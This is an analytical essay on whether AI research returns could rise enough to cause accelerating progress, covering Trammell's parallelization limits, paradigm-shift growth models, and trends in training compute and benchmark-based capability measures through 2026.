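Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a constant λ is unrealistic. He reasons that twice as many workers, machines and materials can produce at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work discover hardly anything more than one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks,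 have people do them simultaneously and combine the results.

Under the Jones law, a field with enough researchers could advance at any speed. In Trammell's counterexample, engineers try to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. If a good simulator already existed, they could run more of the tests in parallel.

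He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. Effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw input or this technology. If a field has 1,000 teams but can coordinate only 300, another 1,000 teams add nothing, so λ is effectively zero. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute.

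Trammell thinks this ceiling has rarely mattered in the past, because methods of coordination improved quickly enough and researchers were usually the scarcer of the two. It could matter much more once AI systems can do AI research, since better software then allows developers to run more "researchers" on the same chips. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the standard model's prediction of accelerating progress survives.
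- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but does not make it accelerate indefinitely.

If Trammell's model is right, we can learn less from past returns. If software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, both his model and the standard one predict that AI systems improving themselves on fixed inputs would not cause an explosion. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome depends on how fast coordination can improve, which no one has measured.

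AI research isn't perfectly parallel, partly because experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Developers also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible setting of a model's parameters at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, too many to store in any structure that light could cross within the age of the universe.

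The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results, and combine what they produce. Machines may be much better at this than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But there would still be a limit, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could reach it.

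Under the Jones law, a one-time jump in the ceiling is a level effect. The long-run growth rate changes only if the ceiling starts to rise faster, for instance because each software improvement also makes coordination easier.

Trammell does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. Automated research could also speed up progress without more researchers if AI systems became more intelligent, if they never left to found rival companies, or if developers learned to make them think more differently from one another. Copies of a model currently tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

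Trammell's model identifies an important quantity but does not estimate it, and he says that researchers have barely studied it. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of λ from that of β. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far investment can raise the ceiling.

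### Ten years with a lower β

The earlier illustrative calculation can also show how much a change in the exponent would matter. Research input still doubles every year and λ is still 0.6, but on the day of the breakthrough β falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which raises r from 0.8 to 1.2. Neither the level of software nor its growth rate jumps that day.

The running total is now A^0.5. It starts at 1 and grows by 42 over ten years, so A reaches 43², or about 1,850, instead of 256.

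| Years after the breakthrough | Software level with β = 0.75 | Software level with β = 0.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 256 | 1,850 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 66,000 | 7.5 million | 114 |

Software improves by 81% in the first year instead of 74%, a difference well within the error of any existing measurement. Growth then approaches 2.3-fold a year, and the lead over software without the breakthrough eventually widens by about 32% annually. That lead takes a little over eleven years to exceed the constant lead from a one-time tenfold gain. A breakthrough that changes the exponent could therefore look much less important for a decade than one that produces only the tenfold gain.

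The assumption that growth doesn't jump on the first day is necessary because the level of A depends on an arbitrary starting date. If an earlier starting date had made A equal 100 instead of 1 at the breakthrough, lowering β from 0.75 to 0.5 with θ unchanged would instantly multiply the growth rate by 100^0.25, or about 3.2. If A had been 0.01, the same change would have cut growth by more than two-thirds. The two cases differ only in the units used to measure A. Adjusting θ to keep growth continuous removes this dependence on units and leaves only the effect of difficulty rising more slowly from that day on.

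A real breakthrough might well change both the exponent and research productivity. In Kortum's model, if the tail index fell from 0.75 to 0.5 while the chance of beating the current best stayed the same, each success would be larger on average and growth would immediately rise by half. Software would then reach about 4,100 after ten years, compared with 1,850 without the rise in productivity. The extra gain from higher productivity levels off at a factor of 2.25.

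Better coordination could also raise r to 1.2. If λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and β stays at 0.75, software reaches about 2,400 after ten years, again with growth held continuous. This is more than with a lower β because a higher λ makes growth respond more quickly to rising input. The result also depends more on the input continuing to double. If the ceiling on parallel work prevented the field from using the extra researchers, the benefit would disappear.

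### Has any breakthrough done this?

A breakthrough lowers β only if it makes research productivity keep rising along with the software level. The drop from 0.75 to 0.5 in the example is equivalent to every later doubling of A making the same research effort 19% more productive (2^0.25 = 1.19). Few inventions have an obvious reason to do this. A faster training method or a simpler architecture gives researchers only a fixed advantage.

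Research tools that improve as AI improves are the most plausible exception. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, finds that better choices produce more research progress per unit of experiment compute. It estimates that this benefit doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of general AI capability. A lower β requires a benefit that grows with capability in this way. But capability also rises when developers spend more on compute, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of better software. It also concerns experiments directed by AI, so it is weak evidence about whether past breakthroughs had a similar effect on human researchers.

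The main evidence that no breakthrough has changed the exponent is the long record of economic growth. Computers spread during the four decades Kortum studied, yet research employment still had to rise sixfold to keep productivity growth roughly constant. If computers had greatly slowed the rise in research difficulty, growth should have sped up as research expanded. American growth did exceed its long-run rate for more than 50 years, but Jones can explain this through better education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, without any change in the exponents.

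Patent data provide no evidence that breakthroughs were making further progress easier. Jones uses a count of patents that other economists classed as breakthroughs because their text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. The count rose about eightfold between 1980 and 2002, but growth in income per person did not rise with it. Either these patents mattered less than earlier ones, or it took more of them to sustain the same pace of progress.

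This evidence gives good reason to doubt that any single invention has permanently raised returns across a whole economy. It is weaker evidence about individual fields, because a change in one field could easily disappear in the national average. Computing is the obvious field to check, since its breakthrough patents grew by 9.1% a year between 1950 and 2002, compared with 2.0% for all other technologies. But patent counts alone cannot show whether this came from higher returns or from faster growth in the number of people working on computers.

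## Do repeated breakthroughs offset diminishing returns in the long run?

Even if no single invention makes research permanently easier, a steady supply of inventions might. On this view, a field moves through a series of paradigms, or families of methods, such as Transformer language models. Researchers gradually use up the good improvements within a paradigm, and progress slows until someone starts a new one with its own stock of improvements. Long-run returns then depend on how often new paradigms arrive and how quickly researchers exhaust each one.

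### Opportunity as a renewable resource

The economist Ola Olsson brought this view into growth theory. Olsson (2000) represents knowledge as a region in a space of ideas. Researchers create new ideas by combining existing ones, and each new idea fills a gap in the region between the ideas it combines. Once the gaps are full, combining known ideas produces nothing new, and only a paradigm shift can overcome diminishing returns.

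Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, treats opportunity as a resource that researchers can exhaust in the short run but renew in the long run. In his model, adding researchers has an ambiguous effect on short-run growth but makes paradigm shifts more frequent in the long run. Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, argues that the cycles arise because drastic innovations are costly and risky, so they are profitable only when incremental work has nearly exhausted existing opportunities and driven profits towards zero.

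Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, turned Olsson's idea into a pair of equations close to the Jones law. With slightly simplified notation, they are:

dA/dt = a · E₁^λ · B^μ

dB/dt = b · E₂^λ · A^ν − dA/dt

B is the stock of technological opportunity. E₁ and E₂ are the research inputs to incremental and radical work, a and b are constants, and the exponents μ and ν lie between 0 and 1. Incremental work goes faster when there is more opportunity, but each improvement uses up an equal amount of it. Radical work adds opportunity, and does so faster when there is more existing knowledge. Radical work doesn't raise A directly, so in this model a radical idea is valuable only for the follow-up research it allows.

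When μ = ν, A and B grow at the same rate, and the model behaves like the Jones law with β = 1 − μ. Setting λ to 0.6 and both exponents to 0.25 gives r = 0.8, as in the earlier worked example. If radical work draws more strongly on existing knowledge, with ν at 0.5, r rises only to 0.86, and it approaches 1.0 as ν approaches 1.

Even with constant renewal, the field therefore still needs more and more researchers. Long-run growth is still r times the growth rate of research input. Making radical ideas twice as easy to find (doubling b) has only a level effect and does not change the long-run growth rate.

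When μ > ν, incremental work uses up opportunity faster than radical work replaces it, and Growiec and Schumacher conclude that growth eventually stops. But their equations seem to imply a milder result if a fixed share of a growing research workforce keeps doing radical work. Adding the two equations shows that A + B rises each year by the growing flow of radical ideas. Incremental progress slows to the pace at which new openings appear, and r settles at λ/(1 − ν).

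### New product lines

Another group of growth models, known as "second-wave" models, also relies on new areas of research. In Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, the growth rate was proportional to the amount of research. Jones proposed his law in 1995 because research had increased enormously while economic growth had not sped up, and models built on that law are called semi-endogenous. Second-wave models explain the same facts by growth in the number of products, which spreads research across more areas.

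Suppose an economy has 100 products, with one research team improving each of them by 2% a year. Later it has 1,000 products and 1,000 teams, and each team still improves its product by 2% a year. Every team is as productive as before, but an economist who looks only at the totals sees ten times as much research and the same growth rate, and wrongly concludes that research has become ten times less productive.

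In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the dispute by measuring research productivity for individual products, including computer chips and crops. They found that it was falling for every product they studied, which contradicts the simple second-wave story.

Trammell argues in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that returns could fall within every product line without falling across the economy. Entrepreneurs might drop a product once it gets too hard to improve and replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement.

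In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), long-run growth stays constant even though every product line eventually stagnates. New firms introduce technologies through research, and established firms improve them through development. As improvements get harder, the established firms run out of ideas and leave the market, and other firms enter with technologies that can still be improved. An earlier version of the model appeared in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025).

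Bloom and colleagues (2017) had already considered part of this objection in the working-paper version of their study. They took the extreme case in which existing products cannot improve and all growth comes from new lines, such as steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor. If new lines offset diminishing returns, a constant number of researchers could sustain growth for the whole economy. But the aggregate data show that sustaining growth took a rapidly growing number of researchers.

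This reply rules out the extreme case but not the combination that Trammell describes. If the number of product lines grows in proportion to the population, the extra researchers spread across more lines, and total research rises without speeding up growth. Both the product data and the national data are consistent with this possibility.

But Trammell has a separate objection to most second-wave models. They assume that more research per product means faster improvement, and that large enough quantities of old goods can make up for a lack of new ones. Under these assumptions, a society could stop making most of its products, move the researchers to the few that remain, and grow faster and faster. Taken literally, almost all of these models imply that it could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time. Any country or large company could have tried a mild version of this, so it is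 hard to believe that this opportunity has always existed.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of the economy. Assuming severely diminishing returns to putting more researchers on one product can avoid this conclusion, but the paper describes that assumption as empirically questionable. Trammell, who doubts how much extra researchers can speed up a project, finds it less strange.

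His own best guess is that rising difficulty explains most of the long fall in research productivity, but not all of it, which seems reasonable. The objection about variety is also weaker against the idea of successive paradigms within one field, because when a better way of training language models replaces an older one, researchers can switch without spreading themselves over a wider range of products.

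### The combined exponent

A short calculation shows how much repeated breakthroughs could add. It is simple arithmetic and doesn't come from a published model.

Suppose that ordinary research within a paradigm has a returns exponent r, and that a windfall multiplies software by J every time research input has doubled K times. As before, a windfall is a gain that leaves the remaining improvements as easy to find as they were. Over K doublings, ordinary research multiplies software by 2^(rK), and the windfall multiplies it by J. Together they produce rK + log₂(J) doublings of software. Dividing by K gives the number of software doublings for each doubling of research input:

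overall r = r + log₂(J)/K

In the worked example, r is 0.8 and research input doubles every year. A tenfold windfall adds 3.32 doublings of software. If one arrives every ten years, research input doubles ten times between windfalls, so K is 10 and the overall exponent is 0.8 + 3.32/10 = 1.13. Software rises 2,560-fold over the decade, compared with 256-fold without the windfall.

| Size of each windfall | Overall r with one every 5 doublings | One every 10 doublings | One every 20 doublings |
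|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 10-fold | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 100-fold | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.13 |

The frequency of breakthroughs matters as much as their size. Halving the gap between tenfold breakthroughs has the same effect as making each one hundredfold. The benefit shrinks if breakthroughs become rarer. If the next tenfold breakthrough takes 40 doublings to arrive, the exponent over those doublings is only 0.88, and it falls towards 0.8 as the gaps keep growing.

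Theory gives some reason to expect a constant K. The search models described earlier produce a roughly constant number of records for each doubling of past research. If we treat breakthroughs as the records in a search for new paradigms, they should arrive about the same number of doublings apart. But J stays constant only if the distribution of paradigms has a Pareto tail, and J shrinks if the tail is thinner.

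The formula also assumes that the gains are windfalls. Each tenfold jump might instead bring forward ideas that ordinary research would have found. In that case, software is about 11 times higher just after each jump than it would have been without the jumps, but only 1.1 times higher just before the next one, and the long-run exponent remains 0.8. Such jumps raise the exponent only if they outpace ordinary research, which for K = 10 would require each jump to exceed 256-fold.

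K counts doublings of research input, so the same K can mean very different lengths of time. Ten doublings take ten years in the worked example. At the historical growth rates that Bloom and colleagues report, they would take about a century in the chip industry and 160 years in the whole American economy.

### Chips and the whole economy

To measure research effort on chips, Bloom and colleagues divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The 18-fold rise mentioned earlier covers 1971 to 2014, and other ways of counting the industry's research give increases of 8- to 26-fold. With the resulting β of 0.2 and λ = 1, the returns exponent is 5, so doubling research input eventually multiplied density about 32-fold.

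This is a high return for an industry often cited as an example of ideas running out. It already includes the effect of any breakthroughs in chip manufacturing during those 43 years, because the density figures include the gains from every method that chipmakers adopted. Estimating r from such a record and then adding a bonus for future breakthroughs of the same size and frequency would count their effect twice. The bonus makes sense only when added to an estimate for periods between breakthroughs.

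Returns are much lower for the economy as a whole. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Epoch AI reports that the 2020 version of the study implies an r of about 0.32, and that Epoch's own replication gives about 0.25. At an r of 0.32, doubling research input eventually raises productivity by only 25%.

The figure of 0.32 covers a period that includes the arrival of the semiconductor and gene editing, so new product lines did not keep research productivity constant. Even if ordinary improvement had contributed nothing, the breakthrough term in the formula, log₂(J)/K, would have been at most about 0.32. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when growth temporarily picked up, but then resumed its long decline.

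The exponents for chips and for the whole economy are not directly comparable, because r depends on what A measures. Bloom and colleagues measured chip progress by the number of transistors per unit of area. If they had measured how narrow each transistor is, the same history would have given an r of about 2.5 instead of 5, because halving the width fits four times as many transistors into the same area. A tenfold improvement in chips might raise national productivity by only a few percent, so we can infer little from the low aggregate figure about whether a tenfold saving in training compute could recur.

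Research productivity in cancer treatment rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell, which hints at the life cycle of a paradigm. For breast cancer, each clinical trial saved about 16 years of life per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s but less than one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. But they do not link the early rise to any particular breakthrough, and a count of trials is a crude measure of research.

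Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* uses 45 years of patent data from American firms and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input is increasing. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also concludes that research became obsolete faster, as firms' new ideas increasingly replaced those of their rivals.

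These findings challenge the explanation more than the aggregate exponent. If a company's invention mostly takes business from a competitor's recent invention, both companies can have productive laboratories while the economy gains little. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. The returns exponent concerns exponential growth, regardless of how many patents it takes to produce it.

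### The record of computer algorithms

Algorithms are more similar to AI software than crops or medicines are. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families. A family is a set of methods that find exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier methods.

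Such improvements were rare. The average family had only 1.44 after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a researcher found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year. Hardware improved more smoothly, whereas algorithms went through long periods without change and then improved greatly in a single step.

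One example is the problem of arranging data in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible on average. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method whose running time grows with the cube of the problem size, and Hu and Tucker found one that is nearly linear. When Sherry and Thompson wrote fifty years later, nobody had found an exact method with better worst-case growth. The two breakthroughs had left almost no room for progress on this measure, so they did not lead to a long series of further gains.

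Researchers also created 23 new algorithm families in the 1970s and improved 34% of existing ones, but both rates were lower in later decades. New families are the closest equivalent in this record to new product lines, so the slowdown is evidence against the idea that new lines reliably appear when old ones become hard to improve.

But Sherry and Thompson do not measure research input, so their data cannot be used to estimate r. They also offer several explanations for the slowdown. Some algorithms had already reached a mathematical limit, and researchers may have made the easy improvements first. Some researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, which the study excludes. If they did, part of the apparent decline is the kind of move to a new paradigm that keeps a field advancing. The study also misses progress in neural networks, because they give approximate answers.

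The study also shows that J can depend on the size of the problem. For nearest-neighbour search, the total improvement is about 15-fold with 100 data points and about 4 million-fold with 100 million. Like the Transformer, a breakthrough of this type becomes more valuable as users take on larger problems, even without further research.

### When will the next AI paradigm arrive?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), offers a rough estimate of how often AI breakthroughs arrive. He was answering people who accept that AI could eventually match human abilities but think this would need a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. Alexander lists the main discoveries behind today's language models:

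- neural networks in the 1950s
- multi-layer networks in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the Transformer and large language models in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so his central estimate is that a discovery of the same importance will take nine more years, and one as important as deep learning sixteen. His 25th percentiles are three and five years, respectively.

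These numbers follow from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within x years is x/(t + x). For the Transformer, t is nine, which gives a 25% chance of another breakthrough within three years, a 50% chance within nine years, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years.

Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so a median wait of nine more implies an 18-year gap between it and its successor. If research input doubles every year, it doubles 18 times in that gap (K = 18), and a tenfold windfall at the end would raise the exponent from 0.8 to 0.98. If the wait is three years, K is 12 and the exponent is 1.08, and if it is 27 years, K is 36 and the exponent is 0.89. We therefore cannot determine from Lindy's law whether breakthroughs lift returns above 1, even if we assume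 their size.

The estimate has other weaknesses. It uses one date and depends on which discoveries count as paradigms. Starting from reasoning models in 2024 would give a median of two years. The gaps in Alexander's list range from two to 43 years. Recent discoveries may also look more important now than they will in a few decades. Finally, people ask about the next paradigm when the current one is doing unusually well or when they suspect it is failing, rather than at random moments.

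Alexander anticipates the objection that the next paradigm will be harder to find than the last. He replies that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems will soon add to it, so he expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts. In this semi-endogenous argument, breakthroughs keep arriving at a steady rate only because research input keeps rising, and the gaps between them would get longer if that growth slowed.

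Alexander also expects a new paradigm to take over wherever language models stop improving, and progress to continue at about the same rate. He thinks developers already have several proposals for new approaches, but they have little reason to risk one while the current approach still improves with more computing power. Olsson gives a similar explanation for why drastic innovation waits until incremental work is no longer worthwhile. If both are right, returns within a paradigm fall as it ages, and much of each breakthrough's gain only makes up for that decline instead of adding to a steady return of 0.8.

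## Did compute and algorithm trends bend when breakthroughs arrived?

If a breakthrough raised the returns exponent, r, software would improve faster for years afterwards, so rates of improvement before and after past breakthroughs are evidence about r. But software also improves faster when developers put more into research, and breakthroughs tend to attract funding, so we also need to look at research inputs.

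Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the same long-run rule as above, that software grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input.

| Software growth after the breakthrough | Growth of research input | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps, then returns to its old rate | Unchanged | A level effect |
| Rises and stays higher | Rises too | r may be unchanged |
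| Rises and stays higher | Unchanged | r has risen |

Suppose software growth in the earlier worked example rises from 1.74-fold to 2.3-fold a year. The software record alone cannot show whether r has risen from 0.8 to 1.2 or stayed at 0.8 while research input started to grow 2.8-fold a year instead of twofold.

The faster growth also has to last. A one-time rise in research productivity, θ, also speeds up software progress, but the extra growth fades. It halves roughly every ln 2/(λn) years, where n is the continuous growth rate of research input. In the worked example that is 20 months, so an observer would need several years of data to tell a temporary burst from a lasting change. Whitfill and colleagues think the half-life is shorter, on the order of months, because research compute has grown so quickly. If research compute grows fourfold a year and λ is 0.6, the half-life is ten months.

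### Deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over much of AI research around 2010 to 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 (95% interval 17 to 29), roughly in line with Moore's law, the rule that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0), so annual growth rose from about 1.5-fold to 4.3-fold.

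Most of the faster growth in compute after 2010 must have come from developers using more chips for longer, which costs more money. Chips themselves did not start improving three times as fast in 2010. Researchers did switch to graphics chips, which suit neural networks well, but a one-time switch cannot sustain faster growth for 12 years.

The compute trend therefore bent, but Sevilla and colleagues see no jump at the transition. The doubling time barely changes if they start the new era in 2012 instead of 2010. 2012 is the more common choice because AlexNet, a deep network that classifies images, beat older methods by a wide margin that year. But researchers had trained networks on graphics chips since at least 2005 and had built networks about as deep as AlexNet by 2010. Speech recognition groups were also turning to deep learning before AlexNet. Because this breakthrough took several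 years, we should not expect a sharp break in any trend.

Because investment growth changed, faster software progress after 2010 would be compatible with an unchanged exponent r. The logarithm of training compute grew 3.7 times as fast as before. If research input sped up by the same factor and r stayed the same, software growth should eventually have become 3.7 times as fast. Only a larger acceleration would suggest higher returns.

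Nobody can check whether the algorithm trend bent when deep learning arrived, because the best-known estimates of algorithmic progress in deep learning begin with AlexNet and nothing comparable exists for earlier decades. Training compute is also an imperfect measure of research input, because the compute dataset includes only each system's final training run, not the trial runs before it. The dataset also has only 19 systems from before 2010.

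A second change came in late 2015, when companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times more compute than expected from the trend. The first such model was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the jump to the larger budgets of big companies and cite an estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a successor. Compute for these large models then doubled every 9.9 months, more slowly than for other models. This looks like a one-time increase in what companies would pay, followed by ordinary growth. But Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models by eye, set a numerical threshold afterwards, and are not confident that the large models are distinct from the rest.

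The growth of training compute did not visibly change after the Transformer was published in 2017. Outside the group of very large models, training compute doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022, and the uncertainty intervals for these estimates overlap almost completely. If software progress sped up during those years, faster growth in the compute used for ordinary training runs probably wasn't the reason. The main estimate of software progress for the period can't show whether it sped up, because it assumes a constant rate from 2012 to 2023.

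Even compute trends, which are easier to measure than software, depend heavily on the choice of dates and models. In 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. A later analysis by another researcher found that growth slowed between 2018 and 2020, to a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses mixed very large models with ordinary ones. Extrapolating either trend would have given badly wrong forecasts for the following years.

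### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute. They then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

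On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the calculation gave a compute-equivalent gain of about nine. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME exam, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Developers probably used less than 20% more compute to train the reasoning models than the models they started from, so extra training compute explains little of the early gain.

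The method has errors in both directions. Reasoning models write far more text before they answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times more with extended thinking. Ho and Berg attribute roughly equal shares of the gain in the Claude models to reasoning training and to this extra thinking time. If we counted the cost of running the model, a fair estimate of the software gain would therefore be lower.

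The fitted curve, by contrast, understates how much additional compute GPT-4o would have needed, and so understates the gain from reasoning. It attributes all of the newer GPT models' improvement to compute, although they also had better training methods.

Reasoning models did little better than other models on some tasks, including a benchmark of creative fiction and GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Ho and Berg had pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. They suspect that reasoning training works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics, but they note exceptions, including a test of visual physics on which reasoning models did clearly better. A tenfold rise in the software level, A, therefore reasonably describes progress on mathematics and science questions, but not progress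 in general.

A tenfold gain is, by itself, a level effect. To tell whether reasoning models also brought faster growth, we need a measure that covers the years before and after they arrived.

### A faster rise in capabilities

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such a measure from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and is about 50% when capability equals difficulty. Overlaps between benchmarks make it possible to compare models never tested on the same questions. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

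The best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar speedup of about 90%, to about 15 points a year on the index's own scale.

This evidence has three weaknesses. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. In the real data, the acceleration was slightly below the twofold threshold they had chosen. The break also came several months before OpenAI released o1.

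A single jump could also explain most of the acceleration in these data. Within families of Meta's Llama models, which share the same training methods, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units on average. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the faster trend had risen about 0.45 units above the old one. A one-time gain from reasoning equivalent to ten times more compute would account for most of that difference. It might also explain why the break appears early, because a line without gaps has to steepen before a jump to fit the points on both sides.

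More recent data make the single jump less convincing. GPT-5 scored 150 points on the index, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, over a period that began almost a year after o1. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the best model would have scored about 159. Another Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found an average gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster pace has therefore lasted more than two years without clearly rising or falling.

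METR's time horizon shows a similar change. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues note that METR had already identified a possible fall in the doubling time in 2024, from seven months to four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the full series since 2019. METR then corrected recent horizons downward by up to 20%. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series is of little use for judging the newest models.

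The two measures cover many of the same models and move closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted converts the index's growth rates to horizon doubling times of 6.4 months before April 2024 and 3.3 months after it, close to METR's seven and four months. The acceleration therefore does not depend on one set of tests, but anything that inflates recent scores in general could affect both measures.

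Whitfill and colleagues treat the same horizon data from 2019 to 2025 as a single exponential trend, with a seven-month doubling time and no bend. They find that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Their forecasts assume that growth in the time horizon will stay proportional to growth in compute. A single exponential fits well when only the last year or so of data lies above the old trend, but it is harder to reconcile with another year of fast growth in Epoch AI's index.

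### What else changed after 2024

The index rises when developers use more training compute as well as when software gets better. In the model used by Ho and colleagues:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k is the gain from more compute with software held fixed, and b is the quality of the software. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the rate implied by the average figures, then the average k of 0.168 means that software growth rose in April 2024 from about 1.8-fold a year to 13-fold. In logarithmic terms this is 4.4 times as fast, or three to eight times as fast using the k values for individual Llama families. Doubling the index's growth rate therefore requires a much larger increase in software growth.

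Research input probably did not speed up that much. If r stayed the same and research input had been doubling every year, input would have had to start growing about 21-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew only about fourfold a year between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. If the calculation is right, either returns rose or the index reflects something other than better software, and there are good reasons to doubt the index.

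The extra thinking time of reasoning models is one of them. A model that writes 20 times as much text scores higher with the same training compute, and the equation above wrongly attributes the improvement to software. Developers can keep increasing this gain by letting each new model think for longer.

Reinforcement learning is another, because developers have expanded it quickly since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model after pre-training. Too little data on these later stages is public to show a trend. But if estimates of training compute leave out a fast-growing stage, they make software progress look faster than it was.

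Developers have also spent much more on data. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of this money pays for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for models. Unlike thinking time, better data raises the software level. But spending on data is part of research input, so a larger data budget can produce progress without higher returns to research.

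Developers might also have trained their models for the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress. This difference could easily have arisen by chance. Targeting particular tests therefore probably explains little of the acceleration, although both groups of benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

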